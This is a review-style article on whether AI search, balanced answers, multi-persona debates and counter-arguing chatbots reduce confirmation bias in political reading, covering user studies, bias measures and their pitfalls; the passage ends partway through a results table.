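# Do AI systems that present opposing arguments reduce confirmation bias in political and social reading?

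## Where confirmation bias enters reading, and what the AI systems try to change

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, attend to and credit information that supports what one already believes. Researchers who study web search have worried about it for two decades, because people often search for what they already think and search engines return what they ask for. Large language models (LLMs), which generate the text in chatbots and AI search, add a new concern because they reply in finished prose, and the reader may never open the documents behind it. LLMs might also help reduce the bias, since they can write out the other side of a political question, present an exchange between invented characters, or argue directly against the reader's view.

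User studies of these remedies have given mixed results. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people changed their beliefs more when a search returned broader results than they had asked for. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, compared a debate among AI-generated characters with a plain two-column display of arguments for and against. The debate neither drew more of the readers' attention to opposing views nor moved them further from their prior beliefs. The results may differ partly because the systems intervene at different points, since bias can enter at several stages between asking a question and reaching an answer.

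### Four points of entry

The wording of a question is the first point at which confirmation bias can enter. Suppose a reader thinks the government should cancel student debt and wants to know more before she votes. She could type "should student debt be cancelled", or she could type "benefits of student loan forgiveness", which presumes that there are benefits. A search engine built for relevance will return pages about benefits for the second query. Student debt was one of three topics that people were given to research in the AI search experiments in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024).

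Next she chooses what to open. If the results include an article against forgiveness, she may scroll past it to one whose headline she likes. Psychologists call this selective exposure, the part of confirmation bias that affects what people look for and open. The bias can then affect her attention. The article she opens may give both sides, but she may read the paragraphs she agrees with and skim the rest. Finally, the bias can affect her judgement. If she reads an estimate that forgiveness would mostly help people with high incomes, she may decide that its method is weak, even though she never checked the method behind an estimate she liked.

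Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, divide a search into querying, selecting, and making decisions. Attention should be a separate stage between selecting and deciding, because several AI systems put both sides on one screen, where readers have nothing to select but can still skip half the text. Eye-tracking can record where they look, but Krämer, Hienert and colleagues (2026) caution in *Escaping the Filter Bubble* that people don't always take in the sentence they are looking at.

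### Unintended slant and motivated resistance

A reader can be biased without wanting to be. Leung and Urminsky separate two habits that the term confirmation bias covers: framing questions so that the likely answer is yes, and noticing and crediting the evidence that fits. To study the first, they asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rate what they believed about it, and write a search term. The slant of the search terms correlated with the beliefs (0.34), yet only 8% of participants said they had chosen their words to confirm what they thought. Leaving those people out barely changed the correlation. People do not always know or admit their motives, so the true share is probably higher than 8%, but most of these searchers seem to have wanted an answer rather than confirmation.

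Similarly, in politics, Leung and Urminsky found that between the 2020 US presidential election and the inauguration, Google users in states with a higher Republican vote share tended to search more for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to the same phrases with Biden's name (a correlation of 0.53). These users may have hoped for a Trump win or only expected one, and we can't tell which from the search data.

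Motivated resistance is different because it persists even when people read the other side's evidence. The classic demonstration is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. For each study, the student read the result, then a fuller account of the method with criticisms of it, and then rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

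Students who supported the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the opposing study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. After reading both studies, supporters reported that their own views had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. This result led to the well-known claim that mixed evidence drives people apart. If it is right, a system that shows both sides could make readers more divided.

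The finding about biased ratings has held up much better than the claim about polarization. Guess and Coppock (2020) gave the same mixed evidence to 118 people in a 2014 online experiment and found nearly the same gaps in rated quality, 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. Their participants also reported moving further apart. But the 1979 design had no control condition. Because every student read both studies, it could not show how either one affected anyone's opinion. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) had earlier described polarization, a shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one, as a real but infrequent outcome of reading mixed evidence.

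So a reader can give a low rating to a study she dislikes and still shift a little towards its conclusion. This is encouraging for two-sided displays, but it also means that her opinion of an argument is a poor measure of how it affected her beliefs. Reading time is also hard to interpret. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people tend to read arguments against their beliefs for longer and judge them weaker, so a reader who spends a long time on the opposing column may be looking for faults.

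The 1979 data also suggest that format may matter. After seeing only the card with a study's result, supporters and opponents moved in the same direction. They reported moving apart only after reading the details and critiques. Perhaps the critiques gave each camp reasons to dismiss the study it disliked, in which case an exchange full of rebuttals could do the same. But Guess and Coppock's participants reported moving towards their own side, or hardly at all, from the first card onwards.

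The right design depends on whether a reader's slant is unintended or comes from motivated resistance. If the student-debt reader has merely phrased her question badly, wider results may be enough. If she resists the answer, she will discount half of them. Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to fail on topics where people actively resist changing their minds, and many political topics are of this kind. The resistance is moderate. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled experiments on partisan bias in the United States and found an average correlation of 0.245, with no difference between liberals and conservatives.

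### Tools built before LLMs

Designers were working on the problem well before they had chatbots. Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt*, built a website where voters list the pros and cons of a ballot measure. Other people's points appear in the margins, and voters can copy them into their own lists with a click. They also set a slider to show how strongly they support the measure. The site ranks points by how often people adopt them and whether those people hold different stances. It therefore affects what voters choose to read, by putting both sides within reach, and how they judge it, since an empty column prompts them to ask what they have missed.

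The team opened the site to Washington State residents before the 2010 election as the Living Voters Guide, covering nine ballot measures. Thousands of people used it in five weeks. Many built lists with both pros and cons, and many adopted points written by people who disagreed with them. Freelon, Kriplean and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Encounters with Political Difference*, likewise reported that users read, acknowledged and wrote arguments on both sides. But these people had chosen to visit a voters' guide, and the team had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the site made its visitors fairer or attracted people who were already fair-minded.

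Older systems tried several ways to make opposing views easier to accept. Some designers highlighted the items that agreed with the reader, or showed them first, hoping the challenging ones would then jar less. Others stressed the expertise of the person who disagreed, or the common ground between the two sides. Sharma and colleagues, reviewing these experiments, conclude that the designs did widen what people read, but often only among people already disposed to be open to other views, who are not the readers designers most want to reach. In one experiment, some readers sought diverse views and others were averse to challenge, and highlighting the agreeable items did not make the averse readers any more satisfied overall.

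In a 2021 experiment, Rieger and colleagues tested a blunter approach on 328 participants with strong views on milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Each participant saw twelve search results, six for and six against. On an ordinary results page, 58% of clicks went to results that agreed with the participant, modestly above the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers hid the more strongly agreeing results behind a warning about confirmation bias that participants had to click through, the share fell to 34%. But participants also avoided results when the researchers hid four at random behind the same warning, so they may simply have been skipping whatever took an extra click.

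*Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 307 people, separated the effect of warning labels from the effect of hiding results. Results that agreed with the reader's view received 53% of clicks on an ordinary page, 41% with a warning label alone, and 34% with both the label and hiding. Of the people who had hidden results on their page, 56% never opened one. The researchers favoured labels without hiding, arguing that hiding steers people who have not stopped to think. They found no evidence that any version of the page changed attitudes. The 104 people who clicked on no results, whom the main analysis excluded, changed their attitudes about as much as the people who clicked, so the articles behind the links were apparently not what changed opinions.

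The same group tested summaries once, with no better results. In *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) showed 212 people an online debate of 18 contributions, with or without a summary of its main arguments. Every summary came with a suggestion to engage with it. The suggestion was neutral for some participants, used a randomly chosen kind of persuasion for others, and for the rest used the kind that a questionnaire indicated would influence them most. Neither the summaries nor the suggestions improved recall of the arguments that participants opposed. Participants showed no confirmation bias in what they remembered to begin with, so there was no such bias for the summaries to reduce.

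### Five kinds of AI system

All of these tools rearranged text that people had already written. An LLM can write the missing argument on demand, in answer to the reader's question. Shi and colleagues add that a conversation with an LLM might engage readers, whereas the older displays left them passive. The tested systems fall into five kinds, which act at different points in the reading process.

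| Kind of system | What the reader gets | Points it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval that follows the reader's slant | Results, or a summary of them, matched to her words | None |
| Two-stance retrieval | Existing texts sorted into for and against | Wording, choice |
| Balanced answer | One AI reply that covers several perspectives | Wording, choice |
| Multi-persona debate | A generated exchange between characters with different views | Wording, choice and, by design, attention and judgement |
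| Chatbot that argues against the reader | Replies that dispute the view she has stated | Attention, judgement |

Retrieval usually follows the reader's slant, and researchers use this kind of retrieval as the baseline for judging the others. It includes conventional web search and much of conversational search, in which an LLM answers questions in a dialogue, often by summarising retrieved documents. The software finds the passages closest to the query and the LLM condenses them, so a question about the benefits of debt forgiveness produces a fluent paragraph about benefits. Sharma and colleagues found that people asked more slanted questions in conversational search than in conventional web search.

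Two-stance retrieval returns arguments on both sides even when the question is slanted. ArgumentSearch, which Shi and colleagues used for comparison, finds articles on the open web and sorts extracts from them into supporting and opposing columns. The student-debt reader still sees both columns when she types her slanted query, though she can skip the opposing one.

A reader who gets a balanced answer no longer chooses among documents, so she cannot choose only the ones she agrees with. Sharma and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage of AI summaries in general. But the model then selects the material and words each side's case. It can also mention the opposing view without giving a balanced answer. In one of Leung and Urminsky's experiments, ChatGPT's replies to slanted questions acknowledged the opposing view, but readers' beliefs still followed the slant of the question.

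In the multi-persona debate system that Shi and colleagues built, the reader enters a topic and an LLM generates characters with different perspectives, each with a profession and a short background. Each character contributes one argument per round, and later arguments take account of earlier ones. The designers hoped that the turn-taking would hold readers' attention, and that readers would think more critically about a debate between other people than about a challenge to themselves. Readers could also edit, replace or delete characters, which again allows selective exposure because they can remove perspectives they don't want to hear.

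A chatbot that argues against the reader lacks that distance. Shi and colleagues describe the format as a persona that counters the user's belief to provoke reflection or a justification. It acts most directly on judgement, where the Stanford students marked down the study they disliked. If the student-debt reader calls an estimate worthless, the chatbot can ask her why and reply to the reason she gives, which a column of extracts cannot do. It is also the only one of the five that needs the reader to take a position first.

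## Deciding what counts as less bias, and how to measure it

Suppose a chatbot persuades the student-debt reader to stop supporting forgiveness. Her opinion has changed, but she may weigh evidence exactly as she did before. Anyone testing these systems has to decide what "less bias" means before choosing a measure, because the usual measures can give opposite results for the same reader.

### Persuasion and reduced bias

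Suppose the reader is 80% sure that forgiveness would mostly help people on low incomes, which is odds of 4 to 1. She reads two equally strong studies, one supporting the claim and one opposing it. Each result is three times as likely if its conclusion is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should multiply her odds by 3 for the first study and divide them by 3 for the second, which leaves her at 80%. If she discounts the study she dislikes and divides by only 1.5, she ends at 8 to 1, or about 89%.

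If the fair reader sees only the opposing study, her odds drop to 4 to 3 and her belief to 57%. Her belief changes a lot even though she treats evidence the same way as before. Belief change therefore depends on what people read as well as how fairly they read it. A balanced system may produce no belief change in fair readers, even though a one-sided persuader can produce a lot.

How often a system changes people's minds is a poor measure of whether it reduces bias. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's opposing stance in 21.0% of cases. On the opinion questions, the experimenters had the AI agree with participants half the time, so a switch there is evidence of persuasion but little evidence about fairness. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge COVID-19 claims that experts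 had already checked. People heard either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser assigned to argue one side, which was the wrong side about half the time. They changed their answers more often with the single adviser (35% to 38% of sessions) than with the debaters (24% to 28%), but ended up less accurate (60.0% against 70.1%).

One solution is to measure how far people's beliefs after reading are from those a fair reader would hold. *Bayesian or biased?* did this using an unbiased Bayesian benchmark, much like the 80% in the example. The method requires a number for the strength of the evidence, which nobody has for a newspaper column about student debt.

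Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose a test that doesn't need a number for the strength of the evidence. Rational and motivated learning "often look similar", they note, but the order of the evidence should not affect a Bayesian's final belief, since multiplying the odds by 3 and then dividing by 3 gives the same result as the reverse. They randomised when participants learned about party endorsements of ballot propositions. A designer could similarly randomise which side's arguments come first. Order can also matter for other reasons, such as tiredness or forgetting, so an order effect would be only a hint of motivated reasoning.

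### Measures for each point of entry

To measure slant in the wording of questions, Sharma and colleagues sort each person's queries by whether they fit her prior attitude, challenge it or do neither. The confirmatory query score is

query score = (consistent queries − challenging queries) / all queries

so three consistent queries and two challenging ones give 20%. Two researchers who did not know which search system each person had used coded a fifth of the queries separately and agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.91). One of them then coded the rest.

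The coding seems sound, but the score is coarse. People made only 3.4 queries on average, so the average score of roughly 15% in conversational search comes to about half a query per person. In a session of three queries, a single slanted one moves the score by 33 points. About three quarters of the queries were neutral, and a score of zero is ambiguous. Someone who asks three neutral questions scores zero, and so does someone who asks one friendly, one hostile and one neutral question, though only the second person looked for the other side. Sharma and colleagues also observed that people wrote longer and more expressive queries to a chatbot than to a search engine. Slant may be harder to detect in a few keywords than in a full sentence, so some of the difference between the two systems could be in how visible the bias is.

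For attention, Shi and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and computed

attention ratio = o / (o + a)

where o is the time spent looking at opposing arguments, adjusted for the length of the text and divided by the number of characters who made them, and a is the same figure for agreeing arguments. They also computed a version from the number of times the eyes came to rest. A ratio above 0.5 means more attention to the opposing side. They divided by the number of characters to make the debate comparable with the two-column display, which gives each side equal space.

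Because readers of the debate could choose the characters, the per-character ratio alone can miss selective exposure. Suppose a reader picks three agreeing characters and one opposing character, and reads each for 30 seconds. She spends 25% of her time on the opposing side. But the average time per character is 30 seconds for both opposing characters (o) and agreeing ones (a), so the ratio is 0.5, which indicates no bias. Shi and colleagues report selective exposure separately, as the share of chosen characters who disagree with the reader (here 1 in 4), and their participants chose about one fewer opposing character than agreeing ones.

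They also dropped sessions with a ratio of exactly 0 or 1, in which the reader had picked characters from one side only. This keeps the comparison of reading habits clean, but it probably makes the debate system look more balanced than it was, because the dropped sessions were the most selective and all came from that system.

Even a correct ratio is hard to interpret, because readers who spend longer on an opposing argument may be looking for faults or struggling with bad writing. Shi and colleagues had predicted that a better system would raise the ratio. When the debate's ratio was slightly lower, they suggested that its opposing arguments were easier to read. They may be right, since participants complained about jargon in the retrieved articles. But if either a higher or a lower ratio can be taken as a sign of a better system, the ratio can't show which system is better.

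The same team measured judgement with a belief change score. For a reader who starts out in favour,

belief change = (stance before − stance after) × (confidence before + confidence after) / 2

and for a reader who starts out opposed, the stance difference is reversed. Stance has five steps, from very opposed to very supportive, and confidence runs from 1 to 5. A positive score means she moved away from her original side. The team left out people who started neutral.

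Averaging the two confidence ratings gives a reader who loses confidence a lower score than one who makes the same change in stance and stays confident. A reader who moves one step and stays fully confident scores 1 × (5 + 5)/2 = 5. A reader who moves one step while her confidence falls from 5 to 1 scores 1 × (5 + 1)/2 = 3, though the reading has plainly shaken her more. If her confidence falls but her stance doesn't change, she scores 0. Multiplying each stance by its confidence rating before subtracting would be better. With stances numbered from −2 to 2, a reader who goes from very to somewhat supportive scores (2 × 5) − (1 × 5) = 5 if she stays fully confident and (2 × 5) − (1 × 1) = 9 if her confidence falls to 1. A reader who stays very supportive while her confidence falls from 5 to 1 scores (2 × 5) − (2 × 1) = 8.

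Either version has a ceiling problem. A reader who starts at "very supportive" can only stay there or move towards the middle. If people answer a little carelessly, those at the ends will drift towards the middle, and the average will be positive even if nobody has learned anything. Shi and colleagues found small positive averages for both systems, but they had no comparison group that read nothing, so we can't tell how much of that was drift.

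Sharma and colleagues looked at judgement in another way. After the search, each participant rated two new articles, one friendly to her view and one hostile, on scales from 1 to 5:

agreement gap = agreement with the friendly article − agreement with the hostile article

The researchers calculated a trust gap in the same way, and a third gap for how extreme each article seemed. A reader who rates the article supporting her view 4 and the opposing article 2 has a gap of 2. Even a fair reader will have an agreement gap, because anyone with an opinion should agree more with the article that supports it. The trust gap comes closer to measuring bias, because a fair reader can trust an article she disagrees with. Participants rated the articles only once, so nobody can tell whether a particular person's gap grew. The gaps are informative only when researchers compare randomly assigned groups.

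In that comparison, the agreement gap was about twice as wide after conversational search as after web search, while the attitudes people reported barely moved in any group. So whether conversational search polarized people depends on the measure. The agreement gap may be the more sensitive one, since a whole step on a six-point attitude scale is a lot to expect from a 20-minute study.

### Alternatives to counting changed minds

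Confirmation bias should leave a trace across many readers: those who begin in favour drift further in favour, and those who begin against drift further against. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a number for testing how language models reason. They fit the line

change in belief = constant + M × prior belief

with beliefs expressed as probabilities. A Bayesian can't predict which way she will move, because if she could, she should have moved already. M should therefore be zero, and a positive M means that beliefs entrench. With M at 0.1, someone who starts at 80% ends up gaining 6 points relative to someone who starts at 20%. The method needs many cases, since a single reader who grows more confident may simply have met good evidence.

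M, the slope of belief change against first rating, would need careful interpretation with human readers. Ratings are noisy, and someone who rates herself too high the first time will tend to come down the second time. If noise makes up a tenth of the variation in first ratings, M will be about −0.1 even when nobody's belief has changed. M can also be negative when everyone reads the same evidence. If a study triples the odds of a claim, a fair reader who starts at 80% moves to 92%, while one who starts at 20% moves further, to 43%. It is safer to give randomly assigned groups the same evidence in different formats and compare M between them.

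Where a question has a true answer, accuracy is an obvious measure. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, balanced their groups so that roughly half the people began with a correct general belief about a topic and half with a false one. That allowed them to count both the people a debate corrected and the people it misled. Rahman and colleagues also checked whether confidence matched correctness, using the Brier score, which is the average of

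(confidence that the answer is right − 1 if it is right, or 0 if it is wrong)²

The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence is from the correct answer, so a lower score is better. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after the AI debate and 0.335 after the single adviser, so with the single adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

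Better accuracy can also come from persuasion rather than less bias. A chatbot that argues only for the truth will make people more accurate without making them fairer, and they would follow it just as readily if it were wrong. It therefore helps, in a study, to have a one-sided adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Accuracy also can't be scored on whether student debt should be cancelled, because that question has no correct answer, although some of the claims people make about it can be checked.

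A reader could also show that she understands the other side by stating its case. *The ideological turing test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) measured how accurately 1,200 people on opposite sides of three British controversies represented their opponents' arguments. Such a test is harder to fake than a questionnaire about open-mindedness, and it doesn't require anyone to change her mind, so the fair reader who stays at 80% can still do well.

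Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, used a version that a computer can mark. People read five views on hunting and answered questions about each. They then took one of the views and labelled its position on five concepts as for, against or neutral. The score is the share of correct labels, and guessing would get a third right on average. People averaged between 44% and 49%. Because a vague answer can beat chance, the team also checked whether each answer fitted the intended view better than the other four. They looked for a tendency for people's mistakes to match their own opinions, and found no clear sign of one. They acknowledge that a low score may mean someone forgot the view rather than misunderstood it.

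Other researchers measure what readers think of their opponents. In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), participants said before and after a conversation whether people who disagree with them have good reasons, morals and intellects. Their answers did not correlate strongly with how engaging or persuasive they found the conversation, so satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had people argue for their own side or the opposite one. They measured animosity separately from position, which is sensible because a reader could come to dislike her opponents less without changing her position.

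No single measure is enough. For a political question without a true answer, the best combination seems to be asking people to restate the other side's argument and comparing trust gaps in a randomised study. The study should also report the share of opposing material that people chose and read. Belief change is worth recording too, but it needs a comparison that separates fairness from persuasion.

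### What the system has to beat

The comparison condition can decide the result before anyone takes part.

| Compared with | What a better result would show |
|---|---|
| Search or a chatbot that follows the reader's slant | The system widens what people see |
| A plain list of arguments on both sides | Its format adds something beyond showing both sides |
| A one-sided adviser | Hearing two sides works better than hearing one |
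| No reading at all | The change is more than noise in the ratings |

Sharma and colleagues' experiments include a striking case. The 75 people who used a neutral chatbot in the first experiment served again as the neutral group in the second. Their query score was about 15%. Next to web search, at 1.5%, the neutral chatbot looks harmful. Next to a chatbot built to agree with its users, at 43%, it looks like a remedy. (The second comparison is also weaker, because the researchers recruited the other groups later.)

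Shi and colleagues chose ArgumentSearch as a demanding comparison. They did not use Google or ChatGPT because earlier work had shown that such tools reinforce slanted queries. Almost any system that shows both sides might do better than a slanted search, so beating one would not show whether debate is a good format. But this choice limits what can be concluded from their null result. Replacing an ordinary chatbot with a debate might still make users' reading more balanced, which the study did not test.

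The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the format. The debate's arguments were short and had no sources, while ArgumentSearch's extracts came with links and some were dense and academic. If the debate had done better, the reason might have been its bullet points rather than the debate format. A cleaner test would put the same arguments, word for word, into both formats.

A baseline can also be too easy to beat. Rahman and colleagues' single adviser was wrong about half the time. That makes the test fair to both sides of a claim, but people probably wouldn't keep using an assistant that unreliable. Beating this adviser doesn't show that a debate would also beat a good balanced answer.

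### Small samples, short sessions and near misses

Shi and colleagues recruited 40 people, mostly students, and had usable data from 37 for the main comparison. With a sample of that size, their test would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations nearly half the time. The test was also one-sided, so it could detect an advantage for the debate but not a disadvantage. Tarvirdians and colleagues, with 63 participants, say that they could detect only large effects and that finding no difference does not show that their two systems are equivalent. Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and their human experiments had 507.

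Shi and colleagues' participants also had little time. They covered eight topics in 60 to 80 minutes, or at most ten minutes each, including the questions, and some said they had no time to read the articles properly. This may have favoured whichever system was easier to skim, and readers with more time might behave differently. Few studies check whether any effect lasts, although Gamba and colleagues questioned their participants again two to six weeks later.

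Participants may also guess what a study is about. They probably can if they state their opinion on abortion, read arguments from both sides, state their opinion again and then repeat this with seven more topics. Several of Shi and colleagues' participants told interviewers that they had deliberately balanced their reading, and one had tried to choose equal numbers of supporters and opponents. They may always read that way, or they may have been trying to be good participants. Everyone used both systems, so trying to be balanced would raise both systems' scores and could hide a real difference between them. Sharma and colleagues gave each person only one system, which makes it harder to guess what is being compared, but not that the study is about bias.

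Some results just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Sharma and colleagues state in advance that they treat values between 0.05 and 0.10 as partial support for a hypothesis. This is transparent but lenient, since ten tests of effects that do not exist will produce one p-value below 0.10 on average.

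Shi and colleagues were less consistent. They state in their abstract that the debate provides a "buffering effect" for people who are especially prone to bias. The evidence is an interaction with a p-value of 0.085 when they measured attention by time and 0.150 when they counted fixations. Another interaction, with p-values of 0.071 and 0.063, suggested that reading opposing arguments changed beliefs less in the debate than in the two-column display. They treated that interaction as not supporting their hypothesis and did not mention it in the abstract. Neither result is strong enough to rely on, and the unfavourable one is slightly stronger. Carro and colleagues handled a similar case better. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one of their conditions, and they reported that the gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests they had run.

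## Handling the slanted question: following the reader's wording or widening the results

When the student-debt reader types "benefits of student loan forgiveness", a system can search for only the benefits or for the costs as well. Most search tools follow the reader's wording, and usually they should, because a question about the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't call for a range of perspectives. But on a contested question, an answer that follows the wording exactly may cover only half of what the reader needs to know.

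### Slanted questions in AI search

Sharma and colleagues provided the first controlled evidence on this problem in LLM search. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt, or federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), and then write a short essay. They randomly assigned each person a conventional search engine, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

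Participants saw no bias in any of the systems, but the chatbot users asked more slanted questions. Links to sources made little difference (a query score of 16.2% with them and 15.0% without), perhaps because people opened fewer than one link per session on average.

People may put more of their opinions into a question when they write to a system that replies in sentences than when they type into a search box. One participant called American colleges overpriced and greedy, then asked whether that was the real issue rather than debt forgiveness. Another wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

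The chatbot users also reacted more one-sidedly to the two new articles they read afterwards. The agreement gaps were 1.79 and 1.89 in the two chatbot groups, compared with 0.80 in the search engine group. The trust gaps were 0.79 and 0.89, compared with 0.35, although only the chatbot with links differed reliably from the search engine. But the essays leaned towards the writer's own side by the same amount in all three groups.

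Sharma and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to the slanted questions. This is plausible, but they don't report testing whether the people who asked the most slanted questions also had the widest gaps, and the systems differed in other ways. The search engine matched words by their sound and spelling, while the chatbots matched passages by meaning. Chatbot users read a summary instead of choosing among articles, and they spent longer on answers that agreed with them (117 seconds on average) than on answers that disagreed (79 seconds). Search engine users also favored their own side, opening an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed.

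These chatbots were neutral in tone, but they retrieved the passages that best matched the question, so a slanted question could get a slanted answer even from a balanced collection of sources.

### A chatbot that leans the other way

One remedy would be to slant the chatbot against the reader's view. Sharma and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, which reused the neutral group from the first. The 148 new participants used a chatbot that either favoured or opposed their own view. Each slanted chatbot drew only on neutral documents and documents from its own side, and followed instructions to argue for that side. The researchers limited the slant because, in pilot tests, a strongly slanted chatbot gave opinions instead of answers and people lost interest.

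In the results of both experiments, a higher number means more bias towards the person's own side. The essay column gives the share of sentences supporting the writer's original view minus the share opposing it.

| System | Query score | Essay slant | Agreement gap | Trust gap | Attitude change towards own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1.5% | 35.4% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.6% | 34.8% | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
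| Agreeing chatbot | 42.9% | 51.7% | 2.44 | 1.24 | 0.27 |
| Opposing chatbot | 12.3% | 15.6% | 1.51 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the slant in people's questions, but the opposing chatbot did not reliably reduce it. A person who hears only the other side may ask about her own side to restore the balance, which would keep her query score high even if she is reading with an open mind.

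Participants who used the opposing chatbot wrote more balanced essays than those who used the neutral one, though the difference was borderline (p = 0.05). They wrote the essays from what they had just read, so the result may show only that they used that material. The agreement gap was also somewhat smaller with the opposing chatbot (1.51 versus 1.84), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But an experiment with about 75 people per group would miss a true difference of that size about three times in four, so a modest benefit remains possible.

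Participants noticed when a chatbot was biased against their views, but they rated the chatbot that agreed with them as barely more biased than the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't rely on readers to complain when a system follows their slant.

### How much the wording matters

People chose their own questions in the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues, so its results cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the person. Leung and Urminsky separated the two effects by assigning the wording at random. Their project had 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, with 9,906 participants in total.

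The research began with 768 people writing search terms on six topics, including nuclear energy and future crime rates. Most terms were neutral, with between 9% and 34% leaning one way, depending on the topic. The lean correlated weakly with what the person already believed (0.13 to 0.24).

The researchers then told 1,658 people what to type into Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Random assignment made the groups' prior beliefs similar on average, so any later difference had to come from the search. After searching, the groups' beliefs differed on every topic, by 0.29 standard deviations on crime rates and as much as 1.39 on nuclear energy. To check that the search terms alone had not suggested an answer, the researchers showed 251 more people identical results on caffeine but varied the search term they said had produced them. People's beliefs did not differ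 by search term.

The effect extended to behaviour. Among 346 Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for the health benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for the risks.

Unlike a list of links, a chatbot answer can mention what the question left out, but readers' beliefs may still follow the question. When Leung and Urminsky gave 774 people a ChatGPT reply to one of two opposing queries, beliefs followed the query by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, even though the replies mentioned the other side. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes the typical reply as about three paragraphs of detail answering the question, followed by a brief "but of course". He concludes that a caveat at the end is not enough, because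 people respond to the relative weight of what they read, so designers should check how much of an answer each side gets, not just whether the answer mentions both.

### Asking readers to correct for their own slant

Helping readers search better would be simpler than changing the system, but getting them to search more does not seem to be enough. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people look up caffeine and prompted half of them to search a second time. Final beliefs correlated with initial beliefs at 0.58 after one search and 0.73 after two. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people corrected their own slant after seeing the first results.

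Prompts to reflect did better than Leung and Urminsky's summary suggests. In another study, they assigned 431 people to search for the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Half considered, before searching, how their beliefs might have differed with the opposite search term. The rest got the same question only after rating their beliefs. The early prompt cut the gap in beliefs between the two search terms roughly in half, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Leung and Urminsky still call the prompt insufficient, and Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs* described the effect as small.

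Still, that prompt had advantages that a commercial product would lack. It supplied the opposite search term, and participants rated their beliefs soon afterwards, so some may have moderated their answers because the prompt had made the study's purpose obvious. Everyday users would also see such prompts many times and might learn to ignore them. *MetaCues* (2026) tested reflection cues inside an AI search tool with 146 people. The cues did not significantly increase the number of queries. People who saw them seemed to ask about a wider range of things when the topic was music, but there was no clear widening when it was social media.

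### Broader results and prior beliefs

Leung and Urminsky found stronger effects when they changed the results instead. Their fourth study is the most informative because it measured beliefs both before and after the search. In it, 751 people rated the health effects of caffeine, searched Google, and rated them again. Half used their own search terms and half typed "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterward among people who used their own terms, and a 0.55-point difference among those who used the broad term.

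A direct test found a difference of 0.14 between the groups (p = 0.029). This is larger than the gap between 0.64 and 0.55, probably because those two numbers seem to have already been adjusted for the slant of each person's search term. With a difference of 0.14, two people who start three points apart would end up about 0.4 points closer if they both used the broad term.

This is direct evidence that broader results reduce the influence of prior beliefs, but the effect is small. The slant of people's search terms accounted for only about 7% of the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Some of the rest is reasonable, since someone who has read a lot about coffee should not abandon her view after a single search.

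The later studies tested changes that a company could make without asking readers to do anything. In each study, participants wrote their own queries and did not know that the system might alter the results.

| Topic and participants | What the system returned | Average belief with ordinary results | Average belief with broader results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and thinking (770) | Search results reflecting positive and negative views | 3.28 | 3.88 |
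| Caffeine (193) | A list alternating between results for the person's term and for a broad term | 4.22 | 4.72 |
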